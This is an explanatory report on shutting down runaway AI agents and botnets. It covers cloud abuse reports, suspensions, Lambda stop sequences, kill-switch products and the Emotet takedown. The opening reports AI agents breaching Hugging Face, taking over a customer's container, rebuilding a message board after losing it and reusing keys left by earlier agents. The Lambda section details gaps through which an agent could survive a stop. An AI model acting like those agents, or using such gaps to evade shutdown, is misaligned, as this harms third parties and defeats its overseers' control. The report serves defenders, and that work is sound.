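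OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days before the actual alert, and probably early enough to prevent the breach, though perhaps not the takeover of the Modal customer's container, which began on July 9.

The estimate is probably somewhat generous. OpenAI made it after the incident, and during its investigation it tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behavior involved. The monitors may do worse on unfamiliar behavior. A page also doesn't help if the person who receives it misjudges it, as happened in June. And frequent false alarms would interrupt expensive research, which could tempt staff to clear alerts too quickly.

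In late August, OpenAI was still developing two further changes. One is a set of company-wide tools that would let responders find and halt tests by workload, agent type or test type. The other would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page within a short period. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. It is also setting clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, a question that mattered on July 7.

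Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the episode more as a failure of security operations than as a result about AI capability. The shutdown record largely supports this, since the worst delays came from missed signals and a decision to let a run continue. But the agents did make the cleanup unusually hard. They rebuilt their message board within days of losing it, and a different model picked up the keys earlier agents had left.

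## Rented cloud machines: how providers respond to abuse reports

When an agent runs on a rented cloud machine and the customer renting it is hostile, unreachable or unaware, everyone else depends on the provider to shut the machine down. Outsiders usually reach the provider through an abuse report, a complaint that a customer's machine is causing harm. Suspending a machine takes little time, so most of the delay comes before the provider decides to do it. The customer may also have other machines that keep running after the suspension.

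### One report's path through Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, accepts abuse reports from anyone. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* say that a report of an intrusion attempt should include the dates, times and time zone, the internet addresses and ports on both sides, and log extracts. The times matter because cloud addresses pass from one customer to another. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, staff identify the customer partly by the address in use when the abuse occurred.

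Many victims of AI agents could not supply this evidence. When an OpenClaw agent attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, he could see its GitHub account but not the IP address it connected from. If an agent attacks a company's servers, the company will usually have an IP address in its logs, but that address may belong to another victim, such as the Modal customer whose container OpenAI's agents took over.

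AWS's Trust & Safety team reviews an abuse report and sends the customer a notice that includes the report and sometimes the logs. If the customer does not reply within 24 hours, AWS may block the resources involved or suspend the account. Customers can ask for more time. AWS sends the reporter an automatic confirmation, then an email when it considers the matter resolved, but it does not promise a deadline or share information about the customer.

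This procedure works best when the customer wants to help. Many do, often because they are victims of an intruder themselves. But a notice gives a hostile customer time to copy the agent to another provider. If the agent manages its owner's email, it may also read the notice before the owner does.

AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice", without waiting 24 hours, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else. An urgent report therefore needs to convince AWS staff that waiting is dangerous.

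A cooperative tenant can act sooner. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* advises tenants to isolate or stop the machine, replace its credentials and rebuild it from a clean image. Isolation can be incomplete, because a rule against outgoing traffic does not by itself block replies on an incoming connection that is already open. An operator who connected to an agent before the rule took effect might still be able to control it until the tenant stops the machine, which ends the connection.

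### What a provider can see

A provider knows which account rents a machine, how the customer pays, how heavily its processors are used, and which addresses the machine exchanges data with. It generally cannot read encrypted traffic, so an agent that calls a remote model looks much like any other program using a web service. An agent that runs its own model may keep expensive processors busy for days, but many legitimate customers do the same.

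A company that controls the physical computer can often inspect the memory of the virtual machines on it, unless the hardware is designed to prevent this. Contracts also limit what providers may do. AWS, for example, promises not to access or use customers' content except to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. Google offers a security service that scans the memory of customers' running virtual machines from outside for signs of cryptocurrency mining and other malicious software. A similar scanner could probably recognize a common harness such as OpenClaw, but finding one would not show that the agent was doing harm.

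Providers can also restrict a type of activity without inspecting each machine. In early 2020, AWS's networks accounted for more than half of one blocklist kept by Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spam and malicious networks. AWS then began restricting direct outgoing email by default.

Unusual activity can also lead to a suspension. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Project suspended for "Abuse Policy Violation" due to n8n testing loop*, a user says an AI scheduling chatbot fell into a loop and made so many calls that Google suspended the project. If the account is accurate, Google stopped an AI workflow that was malfunctioning but not malicious.

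### What survives a suspension

AWS tries to disable only the resources involved in the abuse. This protects the customer's other work but may leave copies of an agent running. Google can suspend a project (a group of related machines and data), a billing account or a user. The table combines AWS's rules with those in Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*.

| What the provider suspends | What stops | What can remain |
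|---|---|---|
| One AWS machine | That machine | Other machines in the same account, including those in other regions |
| A whole AWS account | The services in that account | Machines in other accounts or at other providers |
| A Google Cloud project | Every workload in the project | The project's stored data and the customer's other projects |
| A Google billing account | Every resource attached to it | Projects that use another billing account |
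| A Google Cloud user | Projects that the user alone owns | Projects with another active owner |

Google Cloud marks a suspended project for deletion only after nine months, and full deletion takes about another 30 days, although some stored data is deleted much sooner. The delay protects customers who win an appeal and may preserve evidence, but it also means that an agent's files may still be there if Google restores the project. Neither suspension nor deletion affects backups held by another company or credentials the agent has copied elsewhere.

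### How quickly hosts have responded

Few studies have measured what hosts do about AI agents, but researchers have tested how hosts respond to hacked websites and scams. In *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites* (2013), Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon rented accounts at 22 hosting companies and set up five harmless imitations of common attacks, including a fake bank page, known malicious files and a program that contacted a remote server every hour, as a criminal's bot might. In the first 25 days, only one company warned its customer about any of the imitations, and it took 17 days.

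The team then sent daily complaints about the fake bank page and the malicious files. Half of the companies never replied. Of the eleven that did, seven answered the same day or the next, and one took an average of 16 days. The most common action was to suspend the account temporarily. Some companies threatened to suspend an account unless the customer removed the material, then did nothing when the deadline passed.

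Canali and colleagues also sent complaints about clean websites. One company suspended a clean account the same day, and another deleted all the site's pages. Faster responses therefore carry the risk that anyone, including a malicious agent, could use false reports to take an innocent customer offline.

Staff at three of the companies closed all of the team's accounts within hours of complaints about some of them. The companies apparently shared a support service that had recognized that the accounts were connected. This kind of response could help against an agent with copies in several accounts, if the accounts have something in common.

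The study is old and covers cheap website hosting, where providers have more control than they do over a rented server. More recent interviews suggest that hosts still distinguish between removing harmful content and managing their customers' software. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. Eight of them offered virtual private servers. The companies generally accepted responsibility for removing phishing pages, malware and illegal material, but considered the security of web applications the customer's problem. A host with this view would probably remove a scam page that an agent had published, but might leave the agent running.

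The newest data come from October 2026. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, used an AI system to find 4,042 scam websites and immediately reported them to 71 hosts. When the system found the sites, 17.7 percent were already unavailable. Seven days later, 41.3 percent were unavailable.

Responses varied with the type of scam. After a week, 80.5 percent of sites impersonating banks or credit card companies were offline, compared with 30.9 percent of fake shopping sites. The median time to go offline was about 40 hours for the bank sites and 138 hours for the shopping sites. A fake bank page is easy to recognize, but a fraudulent shop may look legitimate until somebody tries to buy something. Reports about agents may be more like the shopping cases, since sending email or running code is not suspicious in itself.

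Twenty-seven hosts never responded, and 18 acknowledged the reports without saying what action they took. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had contributed to the removal of 583 websites, or about 14 percent of the total. Kaur and colleagues caution that other sites may have gone offline for unrelated reasons, and they had no comparison group of unreported sites.

*INFERMAL* (2025) compared how long reported and unreported phishing domains stayed up. The reports covered 768 domains and went to 22 registrars, the companies that sell website names. The reported domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, and the unreported ones for 61 minutes. Reporting may have made little difference because registrars were already receiving the same information from other sources. No comparable feed of malicious agents' addresses appears to exist.

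Even a prompt removal can come too late. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study, found that the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that anti-phishing organizations detected it about nine hours after the first visit. It is easier to confirm that a phishing site has been shut down than an agent, because victims must be able to reach the site. An agent can work entirely through outgoing connections, so the person who reported it may be unable to tell whether its machine is off.

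### Parler: an identified customer moves elsewhere

Amazon Web Services (AWS) showed how a large provider can stop a known customer when it removed the social network Parler in January 2021. On Saturday, January 9, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler to say it would suspend the company's account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time the next day. The email, published by BuzzFeed News, said that over several weeks AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence, and that it did not believe Parler could remove such posts effectively. Parler went offline the night of the deadline.

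AWS already knew who the customer was and which machines it was using. It spent most of the time deciding to act, complaining to Parler for weeks before giving it roughly a day's notice. AWS also promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move.

Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order AWS to restore the service, finding that Parler was unlikely to win that claim because the contract also let AWS act immediately. Under the June 2026 version of its agreement, AWS still ordinarily gives customers 30 days to correct a breach before terminating for cause, but it can suspend them immediately for a material breach.

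Parler came back online on February 15 through another host, SkySilk, about five weeks after AWS cut it off. An agent could probably move much faster. Parler had to rebuild a service for millions of users while many companies were reluctant to host it, but an agent's harness that calls a remote model can run on one cheap machine. An anonymous customer would also attract less attention from the next host than Parler did.

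### Hosts that refuse to act

Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, want customers whom other companies would remove. They knowingly tolerate abuse and help customers stay online despite complaints. Dutch police seized one such provider, MaxiDed, in 2018, and Noroozian and colleagues analyzed its internal records in *Platforms in Everything* (2019).

MaxiDed had become a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers, rented from legitimate hosting companies, to customers who wanted to use them for abuse. A complaint would normally reach the company that owned the server. That company could shut the server down, but the merchant could supply another from elsewhere. MaxiDed had hundreds of companies to choose from, so pressure on individual suppliers was unlikely to put it out of business. The police ended the service by seizing the marketplace.

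This arrangement remains common. After the departure of CrazyRDP, another bulletproof host, Spamhaus judged that most alternatives were physically located in Western countries and said that many of them split responsibility among separate businesses. Police may therefore be able to reach the machines but struggle to establish who is responsible for them.

Governments have also used sanctions, which forbid people and companies under their jurisdiction from doing business with a host. In 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers and Media Land, the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, and the United States sanctioned Aeza Group. That November, the US Treasury also sanctioned a British company that it said Aeza had used to move its infrastructure after the earlier sanctions.

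Sanctions can deprive a host of suppliers and payment services, but they do not switch off its servers. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counts newly discovered command servers, which criminals use to control networks of infected computers. In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus found 931 on Stark's network, the second-highest total of any host. It found 204 on Aeza's, only 5 percent fewer than in the previous six months. Spamhaus also includes Stark on lists that other networks can use to block traffic. Networks that use these lists can cut off an agent hosted there, but the agent keeps running and can still reach the rest of the internet.

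### Would identity checks help?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal would also have required companies to report certain foreign customers who were training large AI models. The comment period ended that April, and no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the AI reporting requirement, but he left in place a 2021 order that calls for identity checks.

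Without such a rule, providers largely set their own standards. The AWS agreement requires each account to have a valid email address and form of payment. In the 2013 experiment, seven of the twelve large international hosts asked for a photo ID and a copy of the credit card for at least one of the team's accounts, but only one host checked every account.

Spamhaus argues for stronger checks before a customer can use a service. In the first half of 2026, it found 1,017 new command servers at DigitalOcean, 335 at Amazon and 172 at Microsoft, so the problem extends well beyond bulletproof hosts. Spamhaus takes high numbers as a possible sign of weak vetting, although large networks also tend to have more abuse. The totals do not measure how quickly the companies respond.

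Identity checks could help when an agent's operator has rented a machine in their own name. If the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh was renting a server from a host that verified its customers, the host would have known whom to contact, and a court could have ordered it to disclose the operator's name. Verified identities would also make it easier to find the same person's other accounts.

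Identity checks help much less when the account is stolen. Google Cloud notes that cryptocurrency mining on its service usually follows a compromise, such as a leaked credential. The provider may have checked the account holder's identity correctly, but that person is the victim. An agent using the account would also benefit from the victim's record as a trustworthy customer. Borrowed accounts are a similar problem because the owner can pass the check and then hand over the password.

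Abuse of hijacked resources may also take longer to detect. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median detection time of 16.3 days for phishing domains that criminals had registered themselves and 86 days for legitimate domains they had compromised. These figures are for website names, but abuse of a hijacked cloud account with a long history of normal use could be similarly hard to detect.

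Spending limits and alerts address this problem more directly, because they respond to what an account is doing. In *Appeal — GCP Project bibi-3817.. suspended after API key abuse* (2026), a developer describes accidentally publishing a key to Google's Gemini models. By the developer's account, spending rose from at most $5 a day to about $1,924 overnight. An automatic cutoff at $50 would have limited the loss, whoever was using the key. Google suspended the project, and the developer, whose identity was never in doubt, asked for access and a refund.

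## Serverless functions: stopping code that has no fixed machine

An agent can run in short bursts, without a machine that stays on. A cloud provider starts each run when a timer fires, a message arrives or someone visits a web address. Between runs, the agent is only code, notes in a database and rules for when to start again, so there is no process to kill. But every run goes through one provider's control system, so an operator with access to the account can stop the agent by changing settings, without finding the computer it last used. The provider can do the same, or suspend the whole account after a complaint. The main risk is that the operator misses a setting and the agent starts again.

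### A refund agent on AWS Lambda

AWS Lambda is Amazon's service for running serverless functions. Suppose an online shop uses it for an agent that handles refund requests. A timer triggers a function containing the agent's harness every ten minutes, and a customer's web request or a message in a queue also triggers it. The function reads the agent's notes from a database, sends them to a model over the internet, carries out the action the model proposes and saves new notes. If work remains, it puts a message in the queue, which starts another run.

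An ordinary Lambda run can last at most 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Lambda quotas*. Reaching this limit ends the run but does not prevent another. Lambda treats a timeout as an error, and it retries after errors when the function runs asynchronously, meaning that whatever triggered it does not wait for the result. By default, Lambda retries twice, after waits of one minute and two minutes, according to *How Lambda handles errors and retries with asynchronous invocation*. A single event can therefore lead to three runs over 48 minutes. Retries can also repeat harm. If the agent paid a refund just before it timed out, the next run may pay it again.

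### What to cut, and in what order

If the operator finds that the agent is paying refunds it should refuse, the quickest first step is to set the function's reserved concurrency (the number of copies that may run at once) to zero. AWS's *Configuring reserved concurrency for an Event Function* says this stops the function from processing any events until someone removes the limit. It works for every trigger, including any the operator has forgotten.

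A run that began at 11:59 can continue until 12:14. AWS documents commands for stopping some longer types of run, but apparently none for stopping an ordinary one. Other providers do offer such a command. Huawei Cloud's *Stopping an Asynchronous Invocation Request* describes one that cancels a run in progress, but it is available in only two regions and also cancels the function's other concurrent requests.

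Revoking credentials should come second, because it limits what the surviving run can do in those 15 minutes. A Lambda function gets temporary credentials from a role, which is a set of permissions in the AWS account. If the role allows the function to change Lambda's settings, the surviving run could raise its own concurrency limit again. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that denies all access to anyone who took on the role before a cutoff about 30 seconds after the click. Using the button also locks out every other program using the role.

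The order matters because Lambda automatically assumes the role again when something invokes the function, as AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role* explains. If the operator revoked the credentials but left the function able to run, the ten-minute timer would start a new run with working credentials.

Revoking the role's sessions does not cancel keys issued outside AWS. If the surviving run holds a key to the shop's payment service, it can keep paying refunds, so the operator needs to cancel that key with the payment company. Permanent AWS keys also keep working. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that attackers took such keys from the rented machine of a small agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month, and ran up a $14,000 bill for AI models in one day.

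The third step is to remove the triggers: the timer, the web address and the connection between the queue and the function. None of them can run the function while concurrency is zero, but any of them could restart the agent when someone lifts the limit. The operator should not test the stop with an asynchronous request. *Here is one of the most misunderstood aspects of AWS Lambda*, from the newsletter theburningmonk, explains that Lambda accepts these requests even at zero concurrency and holds them in an internal queue, so a stopped function can look as if it is still working.

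Lambda retries the requests in its internal queue for up to six hours by default, although operators can shorten this period. The agent's own queue is on a separate service, Amazon SQS, which keeps messages for four days by default and 14 days at most, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS message quotas*. This queue can look empty while it still holds messages, because SQS hides a message for a set period of up to 12 hours after a function picks it up. The message reappears if nothing has deleted it by then. Some customers also set up a dead-letter queue to store failed events, and replaying those events later may restart the agent's work.

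The operator should deal with the database last, because the notes in it cannot cause any action once the rest is off, and investigators may need them. The operator can copy the notes, then block access to the originals or delete them.

The table gives the longest an ordinary function's agent could last if the operator missed one step and completed the others.

| Missed step | How long the agent could last |
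|---|---|
| Set concurrency to zero | About 6 hours 15 minutes: six hours in Lambda's internal queue, then a final run. Longer if a run can trigger another |
| Revoke credentials | Up to 12 hours for copied temporary credentials; until someone cancels them for permanent keys |
| Remove triggers | No limit: the agent can wake whenever someone restores concurrency |
| Empty the agent's queue | Up to 14 days, if someone reconnects the queue |
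| Secure the stored notes | No limit, but the notes need a new function to act on them |

Sophos' *Detecting the Use of Stolen AWS Lambda Credentials* reports that the credentials have a default lifetime of 12 hours and concludes that they probably outlive the environment that used them. An operator cannot shorten this lifetime with the role's session limit, because AWS's *Update settings for a role* says that the limit does not apply to sessions started by AWS's own services.

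### Runs that last longer than 15 minutes

Fifteen minutes is short for an agent, and AWS now offers several ways to run one for longer. In September 2026, it raised the limit to 90 minutes for asynchronous and most queue-fed runs on Lambda Managed Instances, a version of Lambda with more choice of hardware (AWS, 2026). With the default retries, one event could occupy an agent for more than four and a half hours. Lambda also offers MicroVMs, small virtual machines that can run for up to eight hours.

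AWS's *Lambda durable functions* describes durable functions as a way to build AI workflows that can last up to a year. The function saves a checkpoint after each step. After an interruption, Lambda runs the code again from the beginning but skips completed steps. This helps the agent survive crashes, but it also means that ending one run does not end the task.

A durable execution is still easier to stop cleanly than a chain of ordinary runs, because Lambda tracks it as a single job. One command, described in AWS's *StopDurableExecution*, ends operations in progress and prevents the execution from resuming. Lambda will not retry a stopped execution that began asynchronously. If a queue or data stream started it, however, AWS says Lambda retries the whole batch of events by default, so the operator should disconnect the source before stopping the execution.

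An operator who only sets concurrency to zero could leave a durable execution unfinished. If someone lifted the limit months later, the agent might resume from where it stopped.

For Web Functions, a newer Lambda product for websites, the operator instead sets an endpoint's rate limit to zero, which blocks all its traffic. One function can have ten endpoints, so the operator may need to change ten limits.

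### How Amazon detects loops

Lambda can automatically stop an agent that keeps triggering itself. If the refund agent's function writes a message to the queue that triggers it, each run could start another indefinitely. Lambda attaches a counter to the event and raises it with each run that follows. After about 16 runs, Lambda blocks the next one, according to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*. Detection is on by default and free.

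AWS's loop detection covers loops through the messaging services SQS, SNS and custom EventBridge buses, through S3 file storage, and between functions that call each other directly, but not loops through DynamoDB, a database that an agent might well use for its memory. The function must use a recent enough version of Amazon's software library, because that library updates the counter. AWS does not count automatic retries toward the limit of 16.

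Detection would also miss many agents because it counts the runs in a chain, and every tick of a timer starts a new chain. The count for an agent that wakes every ten minutes therefore never exceeds one. Repeating the same mistake hundreds of times within a single run doesn't raise the count either.

Loop detection can also stop agents that are working properly. An agent that uses one run for each step of a task may easily need more than 16 steps, so its developer has a good reason to switch detection off. Even when detection works, the email telling the account's owner can take 3.5 hours to arrive, and the function's other triggers stay active. A metric in AWS's monitoring service changes immediately, but it only triggers an alert if someone has already set an alarm on it.

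### Spending caps

Many operators discover a runaway function through its cost. The FinOps Foundation's *Catching and Preventing AWS Lambda Looping* describes a development team that installed a Lambda function on the Friday before a three-day weekend. An event that never cleared made the function repeat its work in a tight loop. By the time a finance team happened to look at the company's general spending, Lambda and the analytics service the function used had cost more than $10,000. The company's Lambda bill had never passed $500 a month before. Amazon introduced loop detection later, in July 2023, but it is unclear whether it would have caught this loop, since the repeated runs may not have formed a single chain.

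An AI agent caused a similar surprise in May 2026, InfoQ reports. Its operator had given it full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent set up five large machines, load balancers and Lambda functions, then repeatedly duplicated all of it, though community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

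A budget might not have helped much, because AWS's billing data can be 24 hours old. The possible overshoot is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. Assuming an even rate, the DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour. It would have passed a $100 budget in 22 minutes, but AWS might not have detected this until the next day.

Most of Amazon's spending tools send a warning and leave the code running. Cost Anomaly Detection sends an alert with a breakdown of the cause, and in August AWS (2026) extended it to other companies' models on its Bedrock service. AWS Budgets can also take actions, but it relies on the same delayed data. AWS offers an open-source add-on that can stop or delete resources when spending reaches a threshold, but by default it only notifies the owner.

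A newer AWS feature does stop code. A project's owner can set a monthly spend limit, and when the project reaches it, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources. The feature is meant mainly for experiments and was still available to only a limited number of customers in August 2026. AWS says the owner can raise the limit at any time, so an agent with the owner's permissions might be able to do so too. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that Amazon's engineers are building automatic caps on what an internal project can spend.

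Alerts on actions arrive sooner than alerts on spending. AWS logs the creation of a large machine or a call to a model within minutes. InfoQ recommends setting up alerts on these events before giving an agent any credentials, and running each agent in a separate account with a rule that blocks expensive machines. That rule would have blocked the DN42 agent's first attempt to start a large machine.

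None of this catches an agent that does harm without noticeably raising the cloud bill, as the refund agent could by emptying the shop's bank account.

### Commercial kill switches

If one function serves a thousand customers and the agent goes wrong in a single conversation, setting the function's concurrency to zero cuts off all thousand customers. Several companies sell controls that sit above the hosting service and can stop agents more selectively.

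MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works mainly at the model proxy, a gateway that passes an agent's requests to the model. Its narrowest setting stops a single request. MuleSoft says that once an operator quarantines an agent, none of its proxies will carry the agent's traffic and neighboring agents will refuse its requests. It also says that quarantine disables alternate proxy routes, stored instructions and automatic retries, and that every intervention leaves a tamper-resistant record.

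These are a vendor's claims, and the announcement gives no test results. The design should work for an agent that sends everything through MuleSoft's proxies. But if the refund agent's developer had also given it a key to call a model company directly, the agent could bypass the proxies. A run that already had its instructions from the model and held the payment key could probably finish paying the refund. Lambda would also keep invoking the function until someone disabled its triggers. Khan's poor results for ordinary stop controls give good reason to test these cases before relying on the product.

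MuleSoft also promises that a single Restore command returns an agent to its exact state before the freeze. Freezing an agent over a false alarm therefore does less harm, so operators may hesitate less. But if hidden instructions in a customer's message caused the problem, restoring the exact state would probably restore those instructions too.

TechTarget describes other tools, from Covasant, ServiceNow and Zenity, that trace what agents do and revoke their permissions when they break a policy. There is no common design standard, so a "hard stop" may do different things in different products. TechTarget advises keeping the shutdown switch outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot ignore or change it, and locking or limiting the agent if it loses contact with the switch.

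TechTarget also recommends regular shutdown drills. For an agent on Lambda, a drill should include lifting the concurrency limit within six hours of the shutdown, while Lambda's internal queue may still hold requests, to see whether anything starts the agent again.

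## A botnet with central servers: the Emotet takedown and return

Police were stopping software on other people's computers long before AI agents existed. Much of their experience comes from botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a remote operator controls. The computers may be spread over a hundred countries, and most owners don't know theirs are infected, so police can't visit them one by one. But many botnets receive commands from a limited number of servers, and police who control those servers can cut off all the infected computers at once. Police did this in January 2021 to Emotet, one of the largest botnets in the world, but it returned within ten months.

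### How Emotet worked

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing banking data. It arrived in emails with malicious Word documents. According to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, who then stole data or installed ransomware.

The FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) describes three tiers of servers. About every 15 minutes, an infected computer tried to contact Tier 1 servers from a built-in list of dozens. Most of the Tier 1 servers were web servers hacked without their owners' knowledge. They forwarded encrypted messages to Tier 2 servers, which the criminals rented, and these passed the messages to Tier 3, where the criminals had their control panels.

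This design let the operators update every infected computer by changing a file in one place. But a computer that could not reach a working server got no new commands. A small number of servers can control a huge botnet. NCSC, the Dutch cyber security agency, describes one in which 200 servers, all in the Netherlands, controlled at least 17 million infected devices. The hosting provider took the botnet offline after police seized several of the servers.

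Emotet's long server lists protected it against partial seizures. If one server did not respond, the malware tried the next, and any server the criminals still controlled could pass on new commands, including a new server list. Team Cymru's *Taking Down Emotet* explains that Emotet consisted of three separate botnets, each with its own Tier 1 servers.

Outsiders could map only part of Emotet's server network. NTT Security's *Behind the scenes of the Emotet Infrastructure* (2020) used traffic records from one of the world's largest internet backbones to find 16 Tier 2 servers, some of which had run for months. The paper described a third tier as very unlikely, but police who later gained access to the servers found one.

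### Legal authority in eight countries

German police began with a tip about a server in Brazil whose logs anyone could read. The logs led to a server in Germany, which was a dead end. An analysis of the malware produced better leads, and police went on to monitor many more servers. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by a Frankfurt prosecutor, explains how the authorities then dealt with two legal problems.

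Emotet's server addresses kept changing, so the prosecutors used a "hybrid" court order that combined seizure with technical measures and also covered servers discovered later.

The other problem was that many servers were abroad. The prosecutors asked authorities in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania to act for them, through requests for mutual legal assistance. They drafted these requests with colleagues in each country, because national laws allowed different measures. A new law let Dutch police hack into servers, and Information Age reports that they used it against Emotet. This was especially useful because two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands.

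Britain, France, Canada and the United States also took part, and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, held regular planning meetings. The FBI relied on a US rule that lets a single judge authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. It had already used three warrants when it applied for a fourth on February 22, 2021, to cover another 14 days.

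Police still could not reach some servers, because their countries would not cooperate or their hosts might have warned the criminals. Police therefore asked Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious traffic, whether network operators would block these servers voluntarily. Team Cymru expected about 65 percent to help, but only two of the operators it invited did not. One wanted a legal order, and the other had frozen changes to its network during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

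### From January to April 2021

The takedown took place on January 26. Team Cymru, checking from several parts of the world, saw the number of working Tier 1 servers fall from more than 100 to zero. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reports that another tracker still listed 20 the next day, down from 98, but police may have been running some of those. Britain's National Crime Agency said about 700 servers were taken offline in total, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). That figure probably includes servers with other functions, such as spreading the malware. Ukrainian police identified two people who had kept the infrastructure running.

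Police needed some of the servers running to reach the infected computers. They replaced Emotet's next update with their own file, and the computers downloaded it as usual. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with a list of police servers. The police servers recorded each computer's internet address so that its owner could be notified, and sent no commands.

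The voluntary blocking also helped here, because a computer that could not reach a blocked server kept trying others on its list until it found one that police controlled.

Bertram says that more than 50,000 systems were redirected in this way. That is about 3 percent of the 1.6 million infected computers police had identified, but the police count covers almost ten months, and owners had probably cleaned or replaced many of those machines by then. The American figures are closer together in time. More than 45,000 computers in the United States appeared to be still infected, and about 2,000 had received the file by February 19. To receive it, a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server. Computers that didn't receive it were cut off only as long as every server on their lists stayed down or blocked.

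The police file also contained a removal module set to run on April 25. Hasherezade and Segura, who analyzed it for the security company Malwarebytes, suggest that the three-month wait gave administrators time to collect evidence and look for other infections. The module deleted the settings that started Emotet automatically, then shut Emotet down. It was also meant to move the malware file to another folder but failed to, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

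The module removed only Emotet, so another criminal group could still control a computer through a program that Emotet had installed. Spamhaus' *Emotet is disrupted, but the malware it installed lives on* (2021) had warned about this three days after the takedown.

### The return through TrickBot

The programs Emotet had spread included TrickBot, a botnet with its own operators. The security blog cyber.wtf (2021) reported that on the evening of November 14, 2021, computers infected with TrickBot downloaded a new file, which the blog's systems identified as Emotet. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, found that Emotet's activity soon reached at least half its level before the takedown. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that members of the Conti ransomware gang are commonly believed to have pushed for Emotet's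 return.

Police had taken over Emotet's servers and many of its infected computers, but most of its operators were still free. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the core group was widely thought to be in Russia. The operators could write a new version with different encryption and use TrickBot's machines to spread it. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas at the time of the takedown that success often depends more on detaining the main people for a long time than on seizing their equipment.

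A change to Microsoft Office may have done more lasting damage to Emotet than the takedown did. Emotet infected computers using macros, which are small programs inside documents. In July 2022, Microsoft disabled macros in files from the internet. The operators tried other file types, but their campaigns shrank and then stopped in April 2023. In July 2023, ESET (2023) reported that the botnet was still silent.

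### Other takedowns, and what came back

TrickBot had survived a takedown in October 2020. Microsoft used trademark law against it with help from security companies and telecom providers, and the US military's Cyber Command acted against it around the same time. Ladutska and colleagues report that the companies took down 94 percent of its core servers, but that TrickBot gained more than 140,000 new victims over the next 11 months. The remaining servers may have been enough to rebuild from, and the operators were still at work.

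In August 2023, police from seven countries acted against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the police were already deleting the malware from victims' computers when they announced the operation, and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Spamhaus describes the success as temporary.

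Since 2024, police have carried out repeated strikes under the name Operation Endgame. Eurojust says the operation targets the malware criminals use to first get into a computer, because many other crimes depend on it. The table covers four of these strikes. Its figures come from NL Times (2024); Riehle (2025), *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*; the Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*; and Zorz (2026), *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*.

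| Strike | Targets included | Taken offline or seized | Targets that police or companies had hit before |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee | More than 100 servers | |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, TrickBot, Bumblebee, Latrodectus, DanaBot | About 300 servers | TrickBot (2020), Qakbot (2023), Bumblebee and Latrodectus (2024) |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 106 servers and domains | |
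| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers | StealC (June 2026) |

At least four of the May 2025 targets had therefore survived or recovered from an earlier operation. It is less clear whether StealC, which steals passwords, did the same. Police targeted it in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*) and again in November. It may have recovered in between, or police may have been completing the June operation.

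Police in Operation Endgame have also pursued botnet customers. They used a seized database to find customers of SmokeLoader, a botnet that installed malware for a fee, and detained several of them, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting*. Customers who fear arrest may be harder for a botnet to replace than servers, which it can replace fairly quickly.

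Attackers can also regain access with stolen passwords. Police recovered 27 million stolen credentials in June, and Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports millions more in November. Until the owners change these passwords, anyone with a copy can use them, even if police take down the servers.

### The dispute over changing private computers

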